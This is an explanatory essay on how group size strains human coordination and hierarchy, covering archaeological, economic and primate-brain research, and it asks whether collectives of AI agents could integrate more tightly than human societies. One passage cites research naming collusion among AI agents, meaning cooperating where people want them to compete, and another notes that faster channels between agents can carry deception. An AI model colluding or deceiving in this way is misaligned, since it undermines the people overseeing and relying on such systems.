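# How group size limits human integration, and whether AI collectives could exceed those limits

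## What group integration means and why size strains it

Human groups range from households of a few people to states of more than a billion, and the larger ones tend to have more kinds of official, more specialised work and more layers of authority. One explanation is that decisions become harder to make as a group grows, because more people or families have to agree with one another and the work of agreeing grows faster than the group does. Archaeologists call the resulting strain scalar stress. *From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy* (Perret, Hart and Powers, 2020) defines it as the increase in the burden of organisation as a group grows. Research on the subject began with villages, foraging camps and early states, and now extends to groups of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools and exchanging messages.

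### One decision at three sizes

Suppose a group of foragers has to decide when to move camp. Five people, say a couple with two children and a grandparent, can settle it over a meal. Each knows what the others have seen of the water and game nearby. Anyone can object, and everyone hears the objection.

Five people form 10 pairs, but fifty form 1,225, so a discussion in which everyone answered everyone might take too long to be practical. A group of fifty is somewhat larger than the big dry-season camps of the !Kung San of southern Africa. *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*, a 1982 chapter by the archaeologist Gregory Johnson, puts the average population of those camps at 40. Each camp consisted of three or four extended families of about eleven people. If every family first settles its own view, a camp of fifty needs agreement among only four or five parties. But an objection raised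 between families may force each of them to discuss the question again, which can take a long time. A family that dislikes the outcome can also leave the camp.

At 5,000 people, the group is twice the size of the largest political units in Johnson's table of highland New Guinea societies. Grouping by extended family no longer helps much, since there would be more than 400 families. Most members will never speak to most of the others. Somebody has to gather reports about the water, pick a date to move, tell everyone and deal with the people who stay behind. Those who pick the date may also prefer it for personal reasons, such as having relatives who hold the best ground at the next site. This can happen in a family of five too, but the rest of the family would notice.

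### Coordination and aligned interests

Integration is the degree to which a group's members act as one unit. It has two parts, coordination and aligned interests. Members are coordinated when they share information and decisions well enough for their actions to fit together. Their interests are aligned when they want compatible outcomes, so that each has reason to do its part.

Organisation theorists use a very similar pair. According to *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?* (Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig, 2014), integrating people's efforts takes coordination, which depends on information, and cooperation, which depends on motivation. Integration fails if either one fails. Members can coordinate when they have enough information to act as though they could accurately predict one another's actions. A group can achieve this by communicating better, or by using plans, schedules and rules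 to reduce the need for communication. For example, 5,000 people who all know that the camp leaves at the new moon need little discussion to leave together.

A group can have aligned interests or coordination without the other. If everyone in a camp wants to leave before the waterhole dries up, but families set off on different days and in different directions, their interests agree but they have failed to coordinate. Two hostile camps that time their visits to a well so that they never meet are coordinating successfully, though each would be glad to see the other gone. Business firms fall somewhere between these cases. Puranam and colleagues point out that employees may care nothing for the product or the company's final goal, and contribute within certain limits in return for pay and other rewards. Rewards can therefore align interests among people who share no purpose, though presumably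 only while the rewards continue.

Goodwill does not remove the need for coordination either. Game theorists distinguish social dilemmas, in which each person gains by leaving the sacrifice to others, from coordination problems, in which everyone gains if they can match their actions. Earlier work cited in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* found that a social dilemma turns into a coordination problem once the players care about one another's results. Such players no longer have a reason to cheat, but they still have to work out who does what.

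Research on AI makes the same distinction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Unequal information can produce either. A third category, collusion, covers agents that cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Tight integration is thus a matter of degree, and outsiders may have good reason to want less of it.

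### Three limits on group size

At least three different limits restrict how large a human group can get, and writers often conflate them.

One limit is on acquaintance, or how many people a single person can know. The best-known estimate is Dunbar's number, usually given as about 150 stable relationships. In *Security, Group Size, and the Human Brain*, the security writer Bruce Schneier links that figure to the size of Neolithic farming villages, the size at which settlements of the Hutterites (a communal religious group) divide, and the size of the basic units of professional armies. These are group sizes, which may have causes other than the limit on acquaintance. A village may divide because its members cannot all know each other, but also because they cannot agree or because the nearby fields are full.

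The limit on joint decisions applies to the number of parties. Johnson called the smallest unit that counts as one party in a group's decisions a basal unit, and it may be an adult, a family or a clan. Six clans of the average size in his New Guinea table contain about 1,450 people, far more than anyone could know well, but a meeting between the clans has only six parties. If they reach an agreement, whether it holds depends on what happens inside each clan afterwards.

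Administrative capacity separately limits how many people a government can tax, direct and keep track of. This limit depends on the span of control (the number of people or units that report directly to one superior) and the number of levels in the chain of command. Leaders do not need to know the people they govern or win each person's agreement. Each added level multiplies the number of people the chain can reach, but it also adds a point where information and orders can weaken or change, which economists call control loss.

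Population alone is a poor guide to how close a group is to the second or third of these limits. Johnson distinguished the growth of a population from the growth of an organisation, which do not always happen together. When scattered foragers gather in one large camp, many more parties must agree, although the total population has not grown. Likewise, a state that extends its rule over existing villages has more people to administer, even though the region's population may not have grown.

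### Four responses to growth

Fission, the splitting of a community into two or more independent ones, is the simplest response. It restores a manageable size but ends the community's unity. It also requires those who leave to have somewhere to go, and hostile neighbours or poor land can prevent this.

A group can instead stay together and enlarge its basal units, so that the same number of units holds more people. Johnson called the result a sequential hierarchy, in which people reach agreement within each small unit first and then between units, with no standing rulers. He inferred this arrangement among the !Kung from the sizes of their families and camps, and admitted that he did not know how it worked in practice.

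In a standing hierarchy, which Johnson calls a simultaneous hierarchy, a minority directs everyone else through a chain of command that exists even when no decision is pending. Johnson (1978) argued that such hierarchies can coordinate more activities and hold together more units than a group could manage without them. They also create a new division of interests between those who direct and those who obey.

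Tallies, seals and written documents store information outside anyone's memory, so an order or a record of a debt can travel without the person who issued it and outlast the original conversation. Johnson raised the possibility that some writing systems arose partly to remedy control loss, but left the question open.

Real societies combine these responses. The New Guinea groups in Johnson's table made decisions through clans and also had "big-men", leaders whose position was usually temporary. Johnson thought ceremony could also ease the strain, for instance by prescribing how people should behave towards one another so that they had less to negotiate.

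### Major evolutionary transitions as a standard

Biology offers a standard for comparing how tightly groups hold together. In a major evolutionary transition, units that once lived and reproduced independently become parts of a new individual, as cells did in the bodies of animals and plants. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for such a transition. The parts must depend on one another, so that they can reproduce only as members of the larger unit, and there must be so little conflict among them that the whole behaves as though it had a single purpose. The units first form a cooperative group, which then becomes an integrated entity, typically as its members specialise, come to depend on each other's work and develop signals that coordinate them.

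A body therefore shows both parts of integration in an extreme form, along with mutual dependence. Many groups fall short of this. In the classification by West and colleagues, social aphids have negligible conflict, but their queens can still breed without workers or soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete wastefully to become queens. By the same classification, human societies have neither negligible conflict nor mutual dependence. On this account, larger gains from cooperation cannot make up for remaining conflict, because members who profit greatly from a group may still fight over the profits.

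A group can be integrated for some tasks and not for others, so it makes sense to ask how integrated it is for a given task. West and colleagues describe colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* that act as one unit when foraging and disposing of waste, while the queen and the workers are in open conflict over the ratio of male to female offspring. *Beyond society* (2009) surveys cooperative entities and concludes that the parts of an organism need not touch, be closely related or even belong to the same species, so a collective scattered across many places could in principle qualify as an organism.

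Some researchers go further and ask whether human society is itself becoming a new individual. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, introduced a collection of papers on that idea and called the field still largely speculative. They gave the last word to a sceptic, the biologist Daniel McShea. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, treats one of McShea's objections as decisive. Natural selection builds complex individuals by acting on populations of things that reproduce, but societies mostly persist or expand, and seldom leave many daughter societies that inherit their traits. Even when citizens come to depend on one another so much that they cannot live apart, their society can still be unable to reproduce.

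This is a strong objection to explaining the rise of states the way biologists explain the rise of bodies. It is a much weaker objection to using bodies as a benchmark, because we can ask how much conflict remains inside an army without supposing that armies have offspring. Nejad Kourki, drawing on the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, gives a related warning that matters more for measurement: societies have sometimes become complex without tightening control over their members, so elaborate organisation does not by itself prove tight integration.

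### The question about AI collectives

An AI collective is a set of AI agents that work or decide together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and raises the possibility that agents will come to interact with one another more than people do. Such agents exchange messages far faster than people can talk or read, so they have more bandwidth, which is the amount of information that can pass between members, or that one member can take in, in a given time. If human groups have to split, combine into larger units or accept rulers because their bandwidth is limited, then AI collectives might integrate more tightly than any human society has, and come closer to the integration of the parts of a body.

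The doubtful step in the argument is the inference that more bandwidth produces more integration. More bandwidth directly helps members coordinate, but it does not by itself give them compatible aims, and it may not even help coordination much where their aims conflict. West and colleagues note that signals between organisms stay honest only if faking them is impossible or harms the faker, or if the parties share a common interest. Otherwise, a faster channel can carry more deception along with more information.

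*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* is about whether humans are undergoing, or will soon undergo, a further evolutionary transition. Carmel and colleagues summarise its proposal as a symbiosis between humans and some form of AI, which would require that the effects of their interactions on survival and reproduction pass to offspring. A collective of only AI agents could be tightly integrated without such a symbiosis or this kind of inheritance.

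### What each kind of evidence can measure

Nobody measures integration directly. Formal models show how the number of exchanges, or the time needed to agree, would grow with group size under stated assumptions, but they don't show whether real groups meet those assumptions. Comparisons of brain size across primates and counts of people's personal contacts are relevant to how many people someone can know, but they provide little evidence about joint decisions and even less about administration.

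Psychologists can vary the size of a laboratory group while holding its task constant, then score its decisions and ask members how satisfied they were. The groups in the experiments that Johnson reviewed had between 2 and about 20 members, who met to solve a set problem and did not have to live with each other afterwards. Surveys of firms and public agencies cover far larger groups and record staff numbers, levels of hierarchy and spans of control, but they miss organisations that failed before anyone could survey them.

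Ethnographers observe how people handle decisions that matter to them, including when they quarrel or leave. But it is hard to tell the two parts of integration apart from these observations. Johnson treated serious disputes in !Kung camps as failures to reach consensus, and therefore as a sign of overloaded communication. Yet the most common accusations were about unfair sharing of meat, improper gifts, laziness and stinginess, which look at least as much like conflicts of interest.

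Archaeologists can follow a settlement over centuries, measure its houses and extent, and date its abandonment, but they cannot observe its residents' disputes, and the same remains often allow opposite readings. For example, scholars had generally taken shrines and rich art as signs that a society was doing well, but Johnson suggested that more ritual might instead signal a society in trouble. Early archives record goods, workers and officials, so they show what administrators tried to control, mostly from the administrators' point of view. Historical databases let researchers compare many societies on common scales and test whether size and organisation rise together, though a correlation does not show which drives the other.

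Researchers can control experiments with AI agents more closely than anyone can control human communities. They can change the number of agents, the underlying model or the channel between agents, then rerun the test and read every message. But researchers usually also assign the goals, so these experiments tend to show more about coordination than about whether agents' interests would stay aligned if they could gain by defecting. Large projects by teams of agents are more like ordinary work and produce something people can inspect, such as a working program. However, they are harder to interpret as evidence about group size unless someone has given the same job to a smaller team.

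## Formal models of why larger groups need hierarchy

The simplest model of scalar stress counts the pairs of members who could talk to each other. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs. Doubling a group from six members to twelve therefore more than quadruples the pairs, from 15 to 66, and a group of 150 has 11,175.

This growth is quadratic, meaning that the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the group's size. Johnson calls it exponential, although he correctly calls it a power relationship elsewhere in the same chapter. The difference matters for any group that can speed up its communication. Under quadratic growth, a group that could handle 1,500 pairs instead of 15 could have 55 members instead of six. Under exponential growth, if the load doubled with every added member, the same hundredfold improvement would make room for only six more people.

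### Why the threshold comes out at six

Johnson turned the pair count into a model of performance. He treated the number of pairs as a group's load and set its capacity at 15, the load in a group of six, because laboratory groups seemed to run into trouble above about that size. He reasoned that more exchange brings more information to a decision, so below capacity, performance equals the load divided by 15. Four members form six pairs and score 6/15, or 0.40. Above capacity, performance equals 15 divided by the load. Ten members form 45 pairs and score 0.33, twelve score 0.23, and 150 would score about 0.001. Performance rises to a peak at six members and then falls gradually, much as individuals' performance does when experimenters give them more and more information to process.

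The peak at six is an assumption of this model, not a finding. The measure of load is also questionable, because it counts all 15 pairs in a group of six, although each member has only five partners. A capacity of 15 makes sense for a small meeting in which everyone follows everyone else's exchanges, but villagers do not follow every conversation in the village. If people follow only their own exchanges, the load on each person grows only in proportion to the group, so the model probably exaggerates the strain on large communities. Johnson did allow the maximum size to vary from task to task, because some decisions can be made badly without much harm.

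Johnson had reached the number six in a different way in an earlier chapter, written for Redman, Berman and colleagues' *Social Archeology* (1978). He compared the work of running a group with and without a coordinator. Without one, each pair of members has to keep a channel open and fit its activities together. If each of these two jobs counts as one unit of work, the total for n members is n(n − 1). A coordinator replaces the channels between members with one channel to each member, and spends one more unit dealing with each of them. Someone still has to fit the members' activities together pair by pair, so the total becomes n(n − 1)/2 + 2n.

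Subtracting the second total from the first gives a saving of n(n − 5)/2. A coordinator therefore saves nothing at five members, three units of work at six and 150 units at twenty. But Johnson had no way to measure the different kinds of work and gave them equal weight. If dealing with a coordinator took two units per member instead of one, the savings would start at eight members.

The same arithmetic favours more coordinators as the group grows. Two coordinators, each looking after half the members, cut the work in a group of six from 27 units to 20. Once there are six coordinators, they face the original problem among themselves, and adding a second level starts to reduce the total work. In Johnson's most efficient design, this happens at 24 basic units. The total workload drops at each of these points even though the group is still growing. If real societies follow this pattern, they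 should reorganise in jumps.

### Extra levels extend reach but weaken control

Levels of authority can bring very large populations under one organisation. Johnson's formula for the population a hierarchy can hold is S × C^L, where S is the size of the basal unit, C is the average span of control and L is the number of levels. With villages of 500 people, a span of six and four levels, one ruler directs six officials, who direct 36, who direct 216, who direct the heads of 1,296 villages. The population is 500 × 6^4, or 648,000, and only 259 people rank above the village heads. A fifth level would raise the total to almost 3.9 million.

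Small changes in the span have large effects because the formula multiplies by the span at every level. With a span of five, the same four levels would hold 312,500 people, and with a span of seven, about 1.2 million. But the formula describes potential reach and doesn't account for any drawbacks of adding a level.

The economist Oliver Williamson modelled how control weakens as a hierarchy adds levels in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If 90 per cent of an order survives each level, about 66 per cent (0.9^4) survives four. A ruler also needs information from below to give sensible orders. If reports lose as much on the way up as orders do on the way down, about 43 per cent of the original remains after the round trip.

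Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's picture, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. This kind of distortion can happen even when everyone is loyal, though Williamson expected more of it where subordinates had aims of their own.

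An organisation can still grow despite control loss. With a span of six and 90 per cent control, each new level multiplies the number of workers by 6 and their useful output by 5.4. Total output rises, but output per worker falls, while the wage bill grows with the number of workers and managers. Eventually, another level costs more than it brings in. A firm can delay that point by widening its spans. A hundred workers need three levels of managers if each manager has five subordinates, but only two if each has ten. However, a manager with more subordinates has less time for each, so control may weaken within a level instead of between levels.

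The most debatable assumption is that losses only accumulate. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) defends this assumption against the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, who had argued that monitoring could correct errors along the way. It argues that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true but beside the point, because a recipient can often repair a damaged message. A clerk may spot an impossible date or check an order against a second copy, and digital networks use error-correcting codes to repair messages automatically. Chains that repair errors can be much longer than Williamson's arithmetic suggests, though repair takes time and doesn't help when a subordinate understands an order and ignores it.

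Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a superior with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and gradually loses touch. Control collapsed within 100 decisions in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when they were extended. But an earlier version of the simulation produced no collapse. They thought that was unrealistic and changed the model so that poor requests brought disproportionately poor answers. They had some experimental grounds for the change, but their conclusion that collapse is inevitable depends on it.

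### Sharing out the work of processing information

Hierarchy can be useful even when nobody gives orders. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it needs and by its delay, the time between receiving information and acting on it.

Suppose a firm has to pick the best of 56 proposals, and a manager takes one unit of time to read a proposal and compare it with the best so far. A manager working alone needs 56 units. Eight managers can take seven proposals each and finish their shares in seven units. Four of them then pass their winners to the other four for comparison, two of those pass theirs to the remaining two, and one of these passes a winner to the last manager. This takes three more units, for a total of ten. Schulte and Grüner (2003),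 in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the general formula for Radner's design as N/P + log₂(P), for N items and P managers. (The logarithm is the number of times that P can be halved before one manager is left.)

The result is an unusual hierarchy. Everyone reads proposals at first, including the manager who will make the final comparison, and that manager's three direct subordinates hold different ranks. More familiar designs are slower. If seven managers read everything and an eighth only compares their winners, the job takes 15 units. A regular pyramid of seven managers, in which each superior has two subordinates, takes 18. Schulte and Grüner also modeled managers who sometimes mistakenly discard the better of two options. Radner's design still did better than the other two and picked the best option more often.

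Each added manager helps less than the last. Sixteen managers would finish the 56 proposals in eight units of time, and 32 would need seven. Beyond 32, the time spent combining results cancels the time saved on reading. The delay still grows very slowly with the number of items, whereas 56 people who all had to talk to each other would form 1,540 pairs.

The speed depends on the kind of problem. Managers can divide the work of finding a maximum or a sum because they can combine the partial results in any order. Two families who want to camp in different places can't settle their disagreement this way, because their preferences aren't partial results that someone can add up. Radner's model also assumes that managers have no interests of their own.

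Parallel processing doesn't always require a hierarchy of people either. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) compares Radner's model with a standard one from computer science, in which all processors share a single memory. In the shared-memory model, the steps of the calculation still form a tree, but any processor can perform any step, so no processor has a fixed place above another. Reporting lines appear when each manager has a separate memory and has to spend time on messages. Van Zandt reports that when new problems keep arriving, the most efficient networks of salaried managers are not hierarchical.

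Delay also limits size when conditions change, because a decision based on old information may no longer fit. In one of Van Zandt's examples, an office allocates resources among workshops whose needs keep changing. By his formulas, a single office serving 64 workshops would work from figures ten periods old. Decentralising into eight divisions of eight workshops each would improve local decisions, which could use figures seven periods old, but the central office would work from figures 14 periods old.

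In this model, an organisation has a best size if its managers are paid, and that size shrinks if conditions change faster. If managers cost nothing, its size has no upper limit, although the central office's decisions become less valuable as the organisation grows. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) weighs the same loss of fresh information against two advantages of size: spreading different risks, and sharing information and its costs. *Collective Decision Making and the Limits on the Organization's Size* (1990) also found that the time and expense of making decisions limit a firm's size, even if it can hire as many managers as it likes.

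Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains hierarchy by differences in knowledge. In its model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who solve most of those and pass the rarest ones up again. Each level has fewer people than the one below because fewer problems reach it.

For example, suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve nine out of ten. If a specialist needs a tenth of a day to answer a question, one specialist can support 100 workers. If the workers could solve only eight out of ten, the same specialist could support 50. A firm therefore has to balance the cost of training its workers against the cost of answering their questions. When communication gets cheaper, the firm does better to train workers less and let them ask more often, so they depend more on specialists.

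In Garicano's model, upper levels need to hear only about problems that the levels below can't solve, so they need much less of the reporting that Williamson's managers rely on. But workers have to recognise when a problem is beyond them. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a review by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, concludes that the young empirical literature on modern economies confirms many of the model's main predictions. Firms are a favourable case, however, because employees have already agreed to work under managers.

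### Waiting and cross-talk

Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, proposed a formula that he calls the Universal Scalability Law. It compares the output of N workers or processors with the output of one:

N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

If σ and κ are both zero, ten workers do exactly ten times as much as one. The term with σ stands for waiting, which happens when part of the job has to go through a single point, such as a shared tool or an official whose approval everyone needs. Waiting alone flattens the curve towards a ceiling of 1/σ, so if σ is 0.05, no number of workers can do more than 20 times the work of one.

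The term with κ stands for cross-talk, the effort members spend keeping one another up to date. It grows quadratically, because N(N − 1) is twice the number of pairs, and eventually makes total output fall. With σ at 0.05 and κ at 0.001, ten workers do about 6.5 times as much as one, 31 do about 9 times as much, and 100 do only about 6.3 times as much.

The law applies equally to processors, programmers and clerks. Its two constants have to be estimated by measuring the same work at several group sizes. Engineers can run such tests on computers in an afternoon, but researchers can rarely run them on a village. One clear advantage of the law over Johnson's capacity model is that the data determine where the peak falls.

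In this model, faster communication also raises the best group size more than it raises peak output. If better channels make κ a hundred times smaller in the example above, the best group size rises from 31 to about 308, but peak output only doubles, from about 9 to about 18 times that of one worker, because everyone still has to queue. A hierarchy reduces cross-talk by sparing most members from dealing with each other, but it can lengthen the queue if every decision needs one superior's approval.

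### Leaders and the time needed to agree

The models so far mostly assume a hierarchy and test how useful it is. In *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, Perret, Hart and Powers (2020) asked whether a hierarchy could evolve among people who start out equal. They first simulated how long a group takes to agree. Every member starts with a random opinion between 0 and 1 and has a fixed level of influence. At each step, one member speaks to 30 others, who move some way towards the speaker's opinion. The discussion ends when the members' opinions are close together.

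In the model, groups without leaders took much longer to agree as they grew, up to the largest size tested, 1,000 members. A single influential leader shortened the discussion and reduced the time each additional member added. Several leaders could be worse than one, because each was hard to persuade and gathered a separate following. The leaders had no better information than anyone else, so the benefit came entirely from their influence.

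Part of this result follows from how the simulation handles persuasion. A leader (influence 0.75) moves a follower (influence 0.25) halfway towards the leader's view, while one follower moves another by only 1 per cent of the gap between them. Perret and colleagues set this minimum so that opinions would not always converge on those of the most influential member, but such small steps make leaderless groups very slow to agree. Equals who could persuade each other with good arguments would gain less from having a leader. The simulation measures only how fast a group agrees, and a persuasive leader could quickly bring the group to a bad decision.

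In the second part of the study, influence passes from parents to children with small random changes. Fifty groups, each with about 50 people, carry out a shared task and produce less when their discussions are long. Members whose original opinions were closest to the final decision receive a larger share of the output and have more children. This rewards influence within each group, which should eventually leave too many leaders. But groups with few leaders decide faster, produce more, grow larger and send out more migrants, most of whom are followers. Over thousands of generations, the population settled into a minority of leaders and a majority of followers, and the average group grew to several hundred people.

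Hierarchy did not evolve when leaders could take too large a share or when decisions were not urgent. It also disappeared when each speaker could reach many listeners at once, because large groups could then agree quickly without leaders. In this model, therefore, greater bandwidth reduces the need for hierarchy. The growth of the groups also depends on the assumption that, at first, each extra worker adds more to output than the one before.

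These leaders are informal, like a respected speaker whom nobody has appointed. *Being a leader or being the leader* (Perret, Hart and Powers, 2019) presents a related model in which groups evolved a preference for formal leadership even though setting it up took resources. The advantage of having a formal leader depended less on group size and inequality than the advantage of having an informal one.

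### How anyone comes to rule

All these models show that hierarchy can be useful to a group, but not that rulers gained power because hierarchy was useful. People may need coordination for centuries without getting it, and they may have to obey rulers who coordinate nothing. Johnson acknowledged that his 1978 model describes how organisations respond to growth but does not explain the growth itself. Even the model by Perret and colleagues, which includes a process that produces leaders, leaves out force, so its followers never have to submit to anyone.

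In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that independent villages gave up their autonomy because they were forced to, not for some common benefit. His theory starts with circumscription, meaning barriers that keep people from moving away. In the coastal valleys of Peru, desert, mountains and sea surround narrow strips of farmland. As the population grew, villages fought over that land, and the losers, with nowhere to go, had to pay tribute or accept the victors' rule. Further conquests combined villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states, and the victors needed officials to collect tribute and keep order. In the Amazon basin, land was plentiful and a defeated village could usually move, so war scattered people instead of uniting them.

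Perret and colleagues object that coercion cannot explain the first hierarchies, because armies, tax collectors and propaganda did not exist before hierarchy. They also cite evidence that followers in early societies formed coalitions against would-be bullies. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that one person could dominate a village by force, but it is weaker against Carneiro's theory, which requires only that one village can defeat another. Villages without permanent rulers have often done so.

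The two accounts can also be combined. Conquest and the lack of an escape route can explain why people stay in a group they would rather leave, while the pair count and its successors can explain why a large group that stays together needs some form of organisation. Carneiro had written in 1967 that a society which grows a great deal and stays united "must elaborate its organization". Johnson cited circumscription as one reason why strained groups do not split, but added that the benefits of size could hold a group together without any barriers. For instance, larger !Kung camps lasted longer, perhaps because they could spare more people for hunting, which often fails but brings in a lot of food when it succeeds.

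Usefulness and force may also come one after the other. Perret and colleagues borrow the "iron law of oligarchy" from the political sociologist Robert Michels, who argued in 1911 that growing organisations inevitably come under the control of a few leaders. On their account, a group first accepts influential people because they speed up decisions. Those people then steer decisions towards their own interests, and eventually use the wealth they gain to protect their position. A conqueror could reverse the order by taking power first and making it useful afterwards.

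How rulers share power offers some evidence about which motive dominates. In Johnson's 1978 model, a single coordinator of six or more units should take on a colleague, because two could do the job with less work. He suspected that rulers often refuse because a colleague would take half their power. His chapter in Redman and colleagues lists states whose central governments tried to manage too many units. The Ashanti state in West Africa had at least nine subordinate chiefdoms and communities, and faced attempts at secession. The Bulamogi state in East Africa had twelve territories and frequent revolts by princes. The Yoruba state, by contrast, had a capital and five provinces, and relatively little internal conflict.

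Johnson expressed misgivings about these comparisons. They don't establish a limit of six, because there are too few of them and they were clearly chosen to illustrate the point. They also fit Carneiro's account. Most of the Ashanti units had once been independent chiefdoms, and the military power of the central one held the state together. Such chiefdoms would have had reason to break away even if there had been only three.

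## Brain-size comparisons and counts of personal networks

Models of scalar stress are based on the number of parties to a decision. A separate line of research, which began with monkeys and apes, concerns how many people one person can know. Its best-known result is Dunbar's number, about 150, named after the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar. Managers and software designers have planned around this number, and AI researchers now compare groups of agents with it. Dunbar derived it from the brains of other primates, then supported it with counts of human groups and personal contacts. Either kind of evidence could fail without the other, because people might typically have about 150 friends even if nobody could predict that from their brains.

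### From primate brains to human groups

Primates have unusually large brains, which might help them find food or cope with one another. Dunbar found in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992) that primates with a relatively large neocortex (the outer part of the brain) live in larger groups, but he found no relationship between relative neocortex size and ecological variables. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can follow at once.

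Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, used this relationship to predict the size of human groups. He took 36 genera of primates (a genus is a set of closely related species) and recorded two numbers for each. One was its average group size. He preferred the average to the maximum because a primate group at its largest is usually about to split. The other was the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two numbers:

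log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log CR

The equation log₁₀(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀(CR) relates average group size, N, to the neocortex ratio, CR. The human neocortex has a volume of about 1,006 cubic centimetres and the rest of the brain about 245, which gives a ratio of 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is about 0.613. Multiplying this by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.17, which corresponds to an average group size of 147.8.

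This prediction is much less exact than it looks. The human ratio is about 50 per cent higher than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend the line well beyond his data, a practice he admitted "is frowned on". The line is also so steep that a 10 per cent higher human ratio would raise the predicted group size by 38 per cent, to about 204. Dunbar gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 231, and other measures of relative brain size produced predictions from 108 to 249.

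Monkeys and apes maintain their bonds by grooming, and those in larger groups groom more. Dunbar calculated that people in a group of 148 would have to spend about 42 per cent of the day grooming, while the highest figure recorded for any primate species was about 19 per cent. He proposed that language evolved as a substitute that takes less time, since people can talk to several others at once and while doing something else. Chimpanzee groups averaged about 54 members, so to maintain a group of 148, a speaker would need to reach 2.8 listeners for every one that a groomer reaches. In a university refectory, Dunbar and a colleague found that the size of conversations levelled off at about 3.4 people, or one speaker and 2.4 listeners. If this theory is right, a better way of communicating has already raised the limit on human group size once.

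### Villages, armies and Christmas cards

Dunbar next looked for human groups of the predicted size. Ethnographers' reports on hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers described groups of three sizes: camps of 30 to 50 people; villages, clans or lineages of 100 to 200; and tribes of 500 to 2,500. The middle-sized groups averaged 148.4 people in the nine societies with accurate figures for them.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Dunbar had not specified in advance which kind of group the equation should predict. He looked for groups of about that size at three levels of organisation, which gave him three chances to find a match. Some of the middle-level groups were scattered over a wide area and gathered perhaps once a year for rituals. However, the middle-level groups varied less in size than camps or tribes, as one would expect if a mental limit constrained them.

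Dunbar added examples from other periods. Neolithic villages in Mesopotamia had perhaps 150 to 200 people, an estimate based on 20 to 25 houses per village. That implies about eight people per house; with five, the same villages would have held only 100 to 125. Hutterite farming colonies regard 150 as their limit. Infantry companies in modern armies have 100 to 200 soldiers, and he argued that commanders had learned by trial and error how many men could coordinate in battle.

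Other researchers counted the contacts of individuals. In an experiment that Dunbar cites, Peter Killworth and colleagues (1984) gave 40 people descriptions of 500 invented strangers around the world. For each stranger, participants named an acquaintance who could help pass on a message. They named 134 different acquaintances on average, but the total was still rising slowly at the end of the list. Killworth's team estimated that it would level off at about 250.

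Dunbar gathered eleven counts of personal networks in *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020). Forty-three people's Christmas card lists covered an average of 153.5 people, including everyone in each household. Calling networks averaged 134 people among 26,680 mobile phone users in Europe and 141 among 15,209 in China. American wedding guest lists averaged 144 people, scientists' co-author networks 117, and email networks 250. In a sample of 251 women, personal networks averaged 72. The mean of all eleven figures is 153.6, but this gives the 43 card senders as much weight as the 26,680 phone users.

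These counts also measure different things. In The Conversation's *Dunbar's number* (2021), Dunbar wrote that the number applies to "quality relationships", not acquaintances. But an email contact may be a near stranger, a card may go to a household whose children the sender has never met, and a wedding list combines two people's networks and depends on the budget. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), Dunbar counts 23 studies of networks and communities as confirming a figure of about 150, while acknowledging that individuals vary considerably with age, gender, personality and circumstances. The counts are good evidence that most people keep up with between several dozen and a few hundred others, but poor evidence for any particular number in that range.

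### Circles of 5, 15, 50 and 150

Dunbar describes a person's contacts as a series of circles of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, with the closest contacts in the smallest circle. Each circle contains the smaller ones, and acquaintances belong to larger circles outside. The series draws on *Discrete Hierarchical Organization of Social Group Sizes* (2005), in which Zhou, Sornette and colleagues collected published figures for different types of group and compared the average size of each type with the next. They also used fractal analysis, which can detect sizes that recur at a regular multiple. They found that each level was about three times as large as the one below. They acknowledged that the figures came from small samples, that individuals differed greatly, and that researchers had used different rules about whom to include.

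The multiple is uncertain. Marcus Hamilton and colleagues (2007) found one close to 4 among hunter-gatherer societies, and *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), a review of research on nested groups, gives a range of 3 to 4. The difference compounds, so three steps up from a circle of five give 135 people if the multiple is 3 and 320 if it is 4. *Hunter–gatherer foraging networks promote information transmission* (2021) describes a typical pattern of families with four or five members, bands of about ten families and communities of about thirty families. Such a community would have 120 to 150 people, close to Dunbar's number, but a band would be about ten times the size of a family, which does not fit a multiple of 3 or 4.

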